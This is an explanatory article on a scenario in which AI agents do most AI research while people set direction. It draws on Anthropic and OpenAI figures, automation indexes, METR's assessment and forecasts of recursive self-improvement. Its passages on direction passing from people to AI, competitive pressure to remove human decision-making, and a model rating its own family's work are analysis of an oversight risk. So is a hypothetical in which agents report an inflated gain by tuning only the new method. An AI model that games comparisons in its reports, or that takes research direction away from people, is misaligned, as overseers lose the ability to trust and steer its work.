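# Automated AI development under human direction

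## The scenario and its terms

Automated AI development under human direction is a near-future scenario in which AI systems do most of the work of building new AI systems, while people still choose what to research and judge the results. Engineers at the leading AI companies already delegate some of this work, including coding, debugging and whole experiments, to agents. Agents are AI systems that take many steps on their own towards a goal, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Researchers disagree about how long the scenario could last and how much it would speed up AI progress.

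This version of the scenario comes from *When AI builds itself*, an essay Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the Anthropic Institute in June 2026. Much of the evidence in the essay concerns Anthropic's use of its own Claude models. Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures, and human-directed automation is the second.

### Three futures

In the first future, growth that has looked exponential turns out to follow an S-curve and levels off. One possible cause is that more computing power and data cannot produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, so further progress has to wait for a new idea about how to build models. Another is a shortage of chips or electricity. Today's systems would still spread through the economy, and Favaro and Clark expect that alone to bring major changes.

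In the second scenario, AI development becomes "substantially automated", but people still set research directions and judge results. Each person directs far more work than before, and Anthropic suggests that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Staff would also work with AI systems on tools for checking whether AI output is trustworthy.

The third future is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and develop their own successors with little or no human input. The pace of development would then depend on the supply of computing power and how quickly AI systems find more efficient methods. People would mostly shift to overseeing and verifying the work of what Favaro and Clark call a "virtual lab" run by AI.

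Anthropic gave no percentages for any of these futures. Favaro and Clark wrote of the stall that "we don't believe it's likely", because no capability they can measure has yet departed from its upward curve. They wrote that their evidence suggests "we're likely heading into" the second future. They called the third "plausible" if technical trends continue and AI systems also develop the abilities behind transformative human ingenuity. Elsewhere in the essay, they described recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable".

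These claims leave open the possibility that the second future could quickly give way to the third. Favaro and Clark gave no estimate of how long people would stay in charge of direction, which probably matters more than the ranking of the three futures to anyone who has to prepare.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Its core is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers begin with pre-training, in which they run enormous quantities of text through the network. At each point in the text, the network outputs a probability for every possible next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). A training algorithm compares this output with the word that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to give that word a higher probability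 next time. The task is simple, but according to a discussion paper by the UK government, training on it across varied data produces sophisticated capabilities.

Reinforcement learning usually comes next. Developers give the model tasks, such as a mathematics problem or a broken program, and let it make many attempts. An automatic checker or another model scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. Much of what makes a model useful as an agent comes from this stage. The division into two stages is a simplification, and Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) cautions that real training is much messier.

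Full training runs are far too expensive for trying out ideas, so researchers first test them on smaller models or in shorter runs. The computing power used for these tests is called experiment compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how a successful idea makes its way into a new model. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to measure its effect, and build the infrastructure to test it at scale. They watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training. If the idea succeeds, they merge it into the core training run of the next model. A failure at any of these steps can delay everything else.

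Evaluation means running a model on problems whose answers the developers can score. A fixed set of such problems is a benchmark. Since a single benchmark covers only a narrow range of skills, some organisations combine many into a capabilities index, which gives each model one score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes one, and Anthropic keeps its own version.

### Six phases of research work

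Measuring how much of this process AI has taken over requires a list of its tasks. Economists who study automation usually use O*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. Its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to help here; one task is to analyse problems in order to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI therefore drew up a list for AI research alone, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. OpenAI has since used the categories to sort the output of its researchers' coding agents.

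The last column below matches the phases to the second future. Anthropic did not use this taxonomy, so the match takes some interpretation.

| Phase | What it includes | Who does it under human-directed automation |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | People |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Mostly AI, within a direction that people have set |
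| Build | Code and datasets | AI |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | AI |
| Analyse | Interpreting experiments, models, deployments and outside research | AI does the analysis; people judge whether to believe it |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | AI writes the reports; people announce the decisions |

People therefore keep all of the first phase and part of the fifth. Design is hard to assign because an agent can write a software specification, but an idea for a new line of research may amount to a choice of direction. Epoch AI's team had the same difficulty and divided the tasks that require "taste" more finely than the rest, because researchers disagree about when AI will be able to do them.

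As of September 2026, OpenAI reported a division of labour much like the one in the table. Its people still set priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Agent use had grown in every category since January, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced. That small share is at best weak evidence that agents do little planning, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines.

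The list could also go out of date. Epoch AI notes that future AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all, in which case a list of human tasks would not cover what they do.

### One experiment, with and without agents

Suppose a researcher has an idea for reinforcement learning: give the model credit for correct intermediate steps in a mathematics problem as well as for the right final answer. She wants to know whether the method works. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

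Without agents, the study takes her four weeks. She writes the code, prepares the problems, reserves part of a computing cluster and starts a run on a small model. The run crashes on the second night. She finds the fault and starts again, and the new method eventually beats the old one by two points on a benchmark. She suspects luck, so she repeats the comparison from different random starting points, and the gain shrinks to one point. She has to decide whether one point on a small model justifies an expensive test on a larger one.

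Most of those four weeks went on execution, the work of reaching a goal already set by coding, running experiments, fixing faults and reporting results. Direction means deciding which problems to work on, which to drop and where to use compute. Her choice of this question over others was direction, and so is the decision about the larger test. She distrusted the two-point gain because of her research judgment, often called "research taste" by researchers, which is skill at choosing problems, seeing dead ends and knowing which results to trust.

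When she uses agents, she writes a page of instructions on Monday. By Wednesday the agents have written the code, restarted the runs that crashed, tried several variants and drafted a report showing a gain of three points. She reads it and notices that the comparison is unfair, because the agents carefully tuned the new method's settings but left the old method on its defaults. After they fix this and rerun the comparison, the gain is one point. She then makes the same decision about the larger test, which takes her as long as before.

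Execution, as used here, includes choosing the method for reaching a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic describes how its employees' work changes as they gain experience. A newcomer fixes a button that does not work. Someone more senior gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method alone. The most senior staff decide which problems deserve attention. The first two are both execution, so an agent that designs its own experiments to answer someone else's question is still executing. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) draws the line differently, assigning tasks such as implementing and monitoring experiments to research engineers and experimental design to research scientists.

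The example also distinguishes two easily confused quantities, uplift and acceleration. Uplift is how much more a person produces with AI than without it. If the researcher now finishes four studies in the time that one used to take, her uplift is four. Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff about their uplift in March 2026, and the median answer was also about four for projects they would have worked on anyway, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Acceleration is the rate at which models improve, divided by the rate in an earlier period. If the best score on a capabilities index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 15, the acceleration is 1.5.

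An uplift of four can produce an acceleration of less than four. The researcher presumably tested her best idea first, so the three extra studies may test weaker ones. They may also have to wait for experiment compute. And she still makes some decisions at her old speed, which limits the overall acceleration, an effect known in computing as Amdahl's law.

### From Good's argument to levels of automation

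In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that this idea has come to seem plausible only recently, with models that can program, do mathematics and work coherently over long periods.

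Good's argument starts from a machine that already outperforms people at everything, but human-directed automation does not require one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the feedback can run through an organisation of agents, people, automatic tests and computing clusters, rather than a single program that rewrites its own code, provided that the improvements from one round make the next round more productive. A laboratory under human direction could meet that condition, but an increase in the share of work that AI does is not enough to show that it has.

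Writers differ on how much human involvement the phrase "recursive self-improvement" allows. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* uses it to mean full automation, with no need for human intervention. Some engineers use it far more loosely. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes software in which agents repeatedly improve their own instructions and tools while the underlying model stays fixed. This can be useful, but it is much less than building a successor model.

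Between no automation and full automation there are several proposed scales. Toner and colleagues were reporting on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. They did not number any levels, but they arranged research tasks on a ladder, roughly from the easiest to automate to the hardest:

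1. software and hardware engineering
2. conducting experiments
3. ideation, which includes proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them
4. strategy and leadership, which includes setting direction and priorities

Under human-directed automation, AI would do the tasks on the lower two rungs and much of the third. When Toner and colleagues published in January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for tasks on the upper two. They warned that data on those tasks might stay scarce until shortly before full automation, which would make the end of human direction hard to anticipate.

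Epoch AI rates each task separately, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. In the second future, most of a laboratory's building and running tasks would rate 4 or 5, and its deciding tasks would rate much lower.

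In September 2026, researchers in China proposed a five-level scale of AI development in a preprint on "the last AI built by humans" that had not been peer reviewed. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people largely lead development at the lower levels. At higher levels, AI systems increasingly identify their own weaknesses and decide how to address them, and eventually they improve the way they improve themselves. Direction therefore passes to the AI somewhere in the middle of the scale. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the preprint describes a gradual handover and that there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

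However, a high level of autonomy does not prove improvement. An agent could run a laboratory for a month without human help and not make it any better at research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots and other physical systems, therefore grades evidence of improvement on a separate scale from autonomy. The scale runs from adaptation to one task, the lowest grade, to a verified gain in the system's ability to produce further improvements.

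OpenAI's plans show where the handover might come. In September 2026 the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes that system as one that could set its own research questions, while OpenAI describes a researcher working under human supervision. Both descriptions can be true, because people may keep supervising, with the power to stop a project, after they no longer choose the projects. Human direction in the sense of the second future would then have ended.

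People disagree about how near that point is. Anthropic thinks human-directed automation comes next. Some researchers think AI systems will soon choose the direction as well, which would make human-directed automation a short stage. Others expect people and compute to keep limiting the pace of progress, no matter how much of the execution is done by agents.

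## The case that human-directed automation comes next

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a sequence in which AI systems take over the work of AI research before they take over its direction. Anthropic gave the fuller argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Most progress in AI is incremental.
2. Incremental progress consists mostly of execution.
3. AI systems are taking over execution.
4. AI systems are still much worse than people at choosing goals.
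5. People will therefore spend their time on direction, and each of them will steer far more work than before.

The companies have directly observed that AI is taking over execution and, to a lesser extent, that people still choose the goals. The two claims about how progress happens are interpretations of the field's history. The conclusion is an inference, although both companies see early signs of it among their own staff.

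### Where progress comes from

Favaro and Clark argue that progress is incremental because a single idea rarely changes the field. They name two that did: the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models, and mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Such ideas arrive years apart. In between, developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude has become good at this routine.

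That is probably a fair account of how researchers spend their days. It does not show how much of the progress came from routine work, since one idea like the Transformer could contribute as much as many years of tuning, and Anthropic gave no estimate. But the forecast holds even if rare ideas matter a great deal and AI cannot produce them. In that case, people will keep supplying those ideas while AI does the rest, and progress will be slower than Anthropic expects.

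Equating incremental work with execution is riskier, because someone has to choose what to scale up and decide whether a fix worked. The researcher in the earlier example spent most of her four weeks on execution, but her study was worth something only because she distrusted the two-point gain. Favaro and Clark suppose that direction-setting is a "single-digit fraction" of the work, but they do not say how they arrived at this. The size of the fraction matters a lot, because handing over everything else would let a researcher direct at most 20 times as many projects if direction takes 5% of her hours, and at most four times as many if it takes 25%.

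Favaro and Clark call human-directed automation the conservative reading of their evidence, because it assumes that Claude never acquires good research taste. It is therefore the least they expect if AI systems keep getting better at execution. They also think AI systems may eventually gain taste, as they have gained other abilities they once lacked, which would shrink the human share of the work further.

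### What Claude does at Anthropic

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic counts lines that reached production and that its records attribute to Claude. Those records have gaps, and the remaining lines include code generated by other software, so people probably typed less than a fifth of the total. The company's leaders have publicly put Claude's share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

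Engineers also merged more code. The number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 through 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. (The essay's introduction gives the same multiple, but relative to 2021–2025.) Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, since it measures quantity over quality.

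If engineers merge eight times as many lines as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of them, the other 20% is 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. If Claude writes 90%, the remainder is 0.8 times the 2024 total. These estimates are rough because the two figures may not cover the same people or months, and some of the remainder is machine-generated. Still, most of Claude's code must be an addition to what engineers used to produce. A line count cannot show whether the extra lines are new work or just wordier code for the same work.

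Some of it is certainly new work. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Presumably nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time, but they made the service more reliable for customers.

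Anthropic also measures how often Claude succeeds, using a Claude model that reads records of coding sessions. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer does not know what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

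A lenient judge would raise the score in every month, so the increase is better evidence than the 76% itself. The increase is still imperfect evidence, because people may give Claude different work as they learn what it can do, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload cause short-term swings. The judge could also miss mistakes that users don't notice and therefore don't correct.

Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases, so the results can be compared directly. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times over the starting code. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach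 a speed-up of 4 times.

According to a footnote in the essay, the 52-fold figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and nobody should take it for a speed-up of real training. Developers have already optimised the code for their large training runs, so it has much less room for improvement. The test does show that Claude went from slightly below a skilled person's result to far above it, on the same task, in under a year. The task suits an AI system unusually well, since the system can measure each attempt immediately and the goal never changes.

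The closest thing to a whole research project is an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with one another, and closed 97%.

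The agents needed 800 hours of combined running time, perhaps ten times what the two people worked, and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, which was most of the direction the project needed, and the agents designed every experiment themselves. The method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The project is a good small example of human-directed automation, but it depended on a clear numerical score, which many research questions lack.

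### Anthropic's automation index

Lines of code are a poor measure of the rest of research. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index that covers more of it. The index uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, with the levels renamed AL0 to AL5. The table draws on Mint's account of the index in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and the ranges in the first two rows come from subtraction.

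| Level | Division of labour | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | AI has no part in the work or a smaller part than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large portions of a task under close human direction | Roughly 64% to 74% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises | 26% |
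| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, and builds, tests and deploys the solution without a person | None |

AL4 is very close to what this scenario means by human direction. By Anthropic's own count, about a quarter of its research work had reached AL4 by August, up from under 1% in February.

The 26% is compatible with Claude writing more than 80% of the code. An engineer might break a job into small pieces, have Claude write each one, and correct it as she goes. Claude then writes most of her code, but the work counts as AL3. Claude leads only when she can hand over the whole job.

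The speed of the rise needs more cautious interpretation. If many tasks were just below the border between AL3 and AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved a large share of them across it, and the index would have jumped without an equally large change in what Claude can do. The next 26 points could come as fast or much more slowly, depending on how the remaining tasks are distributed, and two readings are too few to tell which.

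Claude's role in the measurement is another complication. Mint reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and Anthropic wrote in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development that its own models made the ratings. Work records contain what people chose to write down, so if an engineer redoes a task that Claude did badly and doesn't mention it, the records may show only that Claude did the task. A model could also rate work by its own family of models too generously or too harshly. An independent team could check the ratings by rating a sample of the same tasks by hand.

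Anthropic published supporting figures with the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. With so many agents, it is hard to believe that people closely direct each one. But the figure doesn't show how much of the agents' output anyone used.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected the company to have an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had one. The system handles well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

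The definition covers "well-defined" tasks, so people still have to decide which tasks are worth doing and specify them well enough for the system to carry out. OpenAI relied on its own measurements, and its post doesn't give a score that a system must reach to count as an intern. Before the announcement, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*.

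OpenAI published figures on how much its researchers use agents. Until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour a person worked, which was about three quarters of all the hours. They did not necessarily do three quarters of the work, because an agent can spend a whole night on a failed approach or finish a two-day job in 20 minutes.

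Spending gives some idea of how widely researchers have adopted agents. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's prices for outside customers, which would come to more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. Heavy users therefore probably account for a large part of the 3.1 agent-workdays, and a typical researcher may supervise far less than that average. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including project managers and people who build infrastructure.

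In January agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code, but by August they also gave far more technical help and monitored many more training runs. During 2026 attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main internal help channels, and OpenAI does not think the questions moved to another channel run by people.

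The decline in questions posted to the help channel is a more modest sign of automation than I. J. Good's machine, which would have left people with nothing to do. But it may be more persuasive than a rise in lines of code, which is easier to explain as enthusiasm or padding, because nobody gains anything by posting fewer questions. The decline is also evidence about a real bottleneck, since researchers learn nothing from an experiment they can't get running.

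OpenAI draws weaker conclusions from its data than Anthropic does. It expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power has also grown greatly since 2025, so agents can't account for all of the increase. People also had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

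### Evidence that the companies did not produce

The main weakness of this evidence is that the companies measure themselves, and much of what they measure is activity. A laboratory could merge eight times as much code and run three agents for every employee without improving its models any faster. OpenAI admits that the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because its relationship to research progress is uncertain. The companies also have a commercial interest in appearing to automate quickly, and even employees who sincerely believe the claims may be wrong, particularly if they use the product all day. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw both "some marketing" and "a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

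Public tests avoid some of this. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The horizon used to double about every seven months, but has recently doubled about every four. Anthropic puts it at four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. But METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, because that is close to the limit of METR's current tasks. Anthropic's projection of week-long tasks in 2027 therefore goes well beyond what METR can measure.

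The CORE-Bench benchmark is closer to research itself. An AI system gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. This supports the claim about execution, since reproducing a paper doesn't require choosing a research question.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to sensitive internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised the findings in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR concluded that AI speeds up Anthropic's research but cannot yet make the most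 important contributions to model training on its own.

This is the best outside support for the view that execution has advanced further than judgment, but readers cannot check most of it. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose where the redactions mattered. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to put it together. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stands relative to its safety policy.

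Anthropic had already hinted at that position in the filing for its stock-market listing. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the filing's statement that the company "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Companies can be sued for false statements in such filings, so the statement deserves a little more weight than a blog post, although "may" commits Anthropic to very little.

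At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic will begin with a small experiment of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The wait makes sense only if new models contribute substantially to that research. Amodei would also have little reason to ask for a speed limit now if he expected people to keep directing AI development for many years whatever the law said.

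## The case that human direction will soon be automated too

Some forecasters accept Anthropic's account of how AI takes over execution but expect it to take over direction soon afterwards. On this view, human-directed automation is a short stage on the way to recursive self-improvement. The argument has three steps:

1. Research judgment is a skill, and AI systems will learn it through training as they have learned others.
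2. AI already makes research faster, so that training will come sooner.
3. Competition rewards the company that removes its slowest human step, so people will not keep direction for long once AI systems can handle it.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, that AI systems will learn to choose good projects. If they never do, faster research only brings progress to its limit sooner, and a company that lets them direct its research will fall behind.

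### Judgment as one more skill

AI systems used to fail at explaining why a joke is funny, working out what another person believes, and solving riddles about language, but they later learned to do all three. Anthropic suggests that research taste "might be just another AI capability" of this kind. The comparison gives some support to that view, but it includes only abilities that AI systems did acquire. Models can also learn about jokes from a great deal of text, whereas researchers seldom write down why they dropped a project.

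Developers could also train research judgment directly, because reinforcement learning works wherever they can score attempts, and they can score some research decisions. A laboratory could ask a model to choose between two experiments, run both, and reward the model for picking the one that worked. This would probably teach judgment about small experiments first. A decision to spend a year on a new kind of network comes up rarely and takes a year to score, so people might go on making those decisions longest. Early tests on narrow questions suggest that Claude's judgment is improving.

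AI systems may not need great judgment. Anthropic argues that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how soon it gets the results. If so, agents with mediocre judgment could compensate by trying more ideas, given enough compute. Human direction would then contribute less than researchers might hope.

### When progress speeds itself up

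The second step relies on a feedback loop. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a company that hands much of its coding and experimentation to AI, so its next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still.

Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so AI progress speeds itself up only if each gain in AI ability yields more research than the next gain requires.

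Suppose a laboratory's models improve in equal steps. Each step multiplies the laboratory's monthly research output by *a*, but the next step needs *b* times as much research. Each step then takes *b*/*a* times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if *a* is larger than *b* and slows down if *a* is smaller.

Let *b* be 1.5, so that every step needs 50% more research than the last:

- **A loop that grows:** each step doubles research output (*a* = 2). The steps take 12, 9, 7 and 5 months, and keep getting shorter.
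- **A loop that fades:** each step raises research output by 20% (*a* = 1.2). The steps take 12, 15, 19 and 23 months, and keep getting longer.

In the first case, the formula fits an unlimited number of steps into four years, so some limit missing from the formula would have to apply. The second case is easier to misread because AI speeds up research there too. Without AI, the steps would take 12, 18, 27 and about 40 months. Employees could therefore truthfully report that AI makes them faster even while the loop at their company is fading.

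The rate at which models improve is better evidence. METR estimates that this rate has roughly doubled at Anthropic, mostly because of AI, and this estimate persuaded several forecasters that the loop is growing. But one doubling isn't conclusive, because the arrival of good agents could raise research output a great deal once, and the next improvement in those agents could raise it much less.

Limited compute can keep *a* low, because better agents still need compute to run their experiments. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated earlier in 2026 that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times. Human direction can also keep *a* low. By Amdahl's law, if people keep making decisions at their old speed, each improvement in the agents adds less research than the last. The loop then fades unless AI systems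 take over the decisions as well, so a company in that position would have a strong reason to let them.

### The pressure to hand over direction

Toner and colleagues expect competition to push developers to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects. If one developer waits a day for a person to choose the next experiment and its rival doesn't, the rival gets more research out of an equally large cluster. Choosing what to work on already seems to be a constraint at Anthropic, where staff working with Claude generate far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

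An agreement to keep people in charge would be difficult to enforce. Anthropic makes a similar argument about pauses in development, saying that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever continues in secret could take the lead. A rule about who chooses research directions might be even harder to check. An inspector can find out whether a manager approved a project, but it is harder to find out whether she only accepted an agent's recommendation.

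Google may be moving the same way as Anthropic and OpenAI. In the personal newsletter *2027*, The Random Archivist quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". The quotation is second-hand, and Brin was describing researchers and models working together, which is compatible with human direction.

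Competition is also too weak a force to support the argument. Companies can fall behind through bad decisions as well as slow ones, and a laboratory that hands over direction too early will waste compute on poor projects. Competition therefore shortens the delay between AI judgment becoming good enough and a company relying on it, but does much less to determine when the judgment becomes good enough. Companies can also want to slow down, although supporting a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

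### Forecasts for the end of human direction

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. The group's milestones include an *automated coder* and a *superhuman AI researcher*. The first is AI that codes so well that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is AI that does research so well that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

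In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved executive director Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier. It also clarified that the forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

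The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of reaching this milestone before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

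Others have also given dates. Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's June essay, published probabilities in May, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. In November, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation index. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Todd's result in his newsletter, TheZvi, and later gave his own estimate there in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. OpenAI has a target instead of a forecast, and in November it said it was "making strong progress".

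| Who | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | An AI system trains a more powerful successor with no human involved | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Todd, November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | By mid-2027 |
| Todd, November 2026 | Near full automation of that research | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
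| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |

These events would affect human direction differently. Clark's would clearly end it. A superhuman AI researcher might not, because the definition compares AI working alone with people working alone. A company could have such a system and still get better results with people choosing its projects, at least for a while. An automated coder might not affect human direction at all.

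In the first of his two posts, Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation of METR's finding puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In the second, which gives his own forecast, he called shorter timelines directionally correct but worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. He would still be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had tried to slow down.

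The agreement among these forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people most worried about such risks as a small world, and many of them were reacting to the same report. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues described, some participants with strong views expected rapid progress towards very high automation, while others expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Most of the forecasters in the table hold the first view.

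### How far the trends can be trusted

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach their forecast. Extending the recent improvement in research taste along a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Extending employees' reports of their uplift gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's automation index gives late 2027. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up progress.

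These methods share much of their evidence, including Anthropic's figures and METR's interpretation of them, so an error in that evidence could shift several dates at once. The group's record is another reason for caution. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods for forecasting an automated coder gave nearly the same answer, but even the group's most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's report implied three months later. The forecasters were right to change their minds after that surprise, but another could move the dates in either direction.

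The date the August method gives also depends heavily on the starting point. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers at AI companies 2 times as fast, an uplift of 2, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Because an uplift of 1 means no help, he tracked the uplift minus 1, which he expected to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028. If the uplift was already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, the same calculation gives September 2027. If it was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date is spring 2030.

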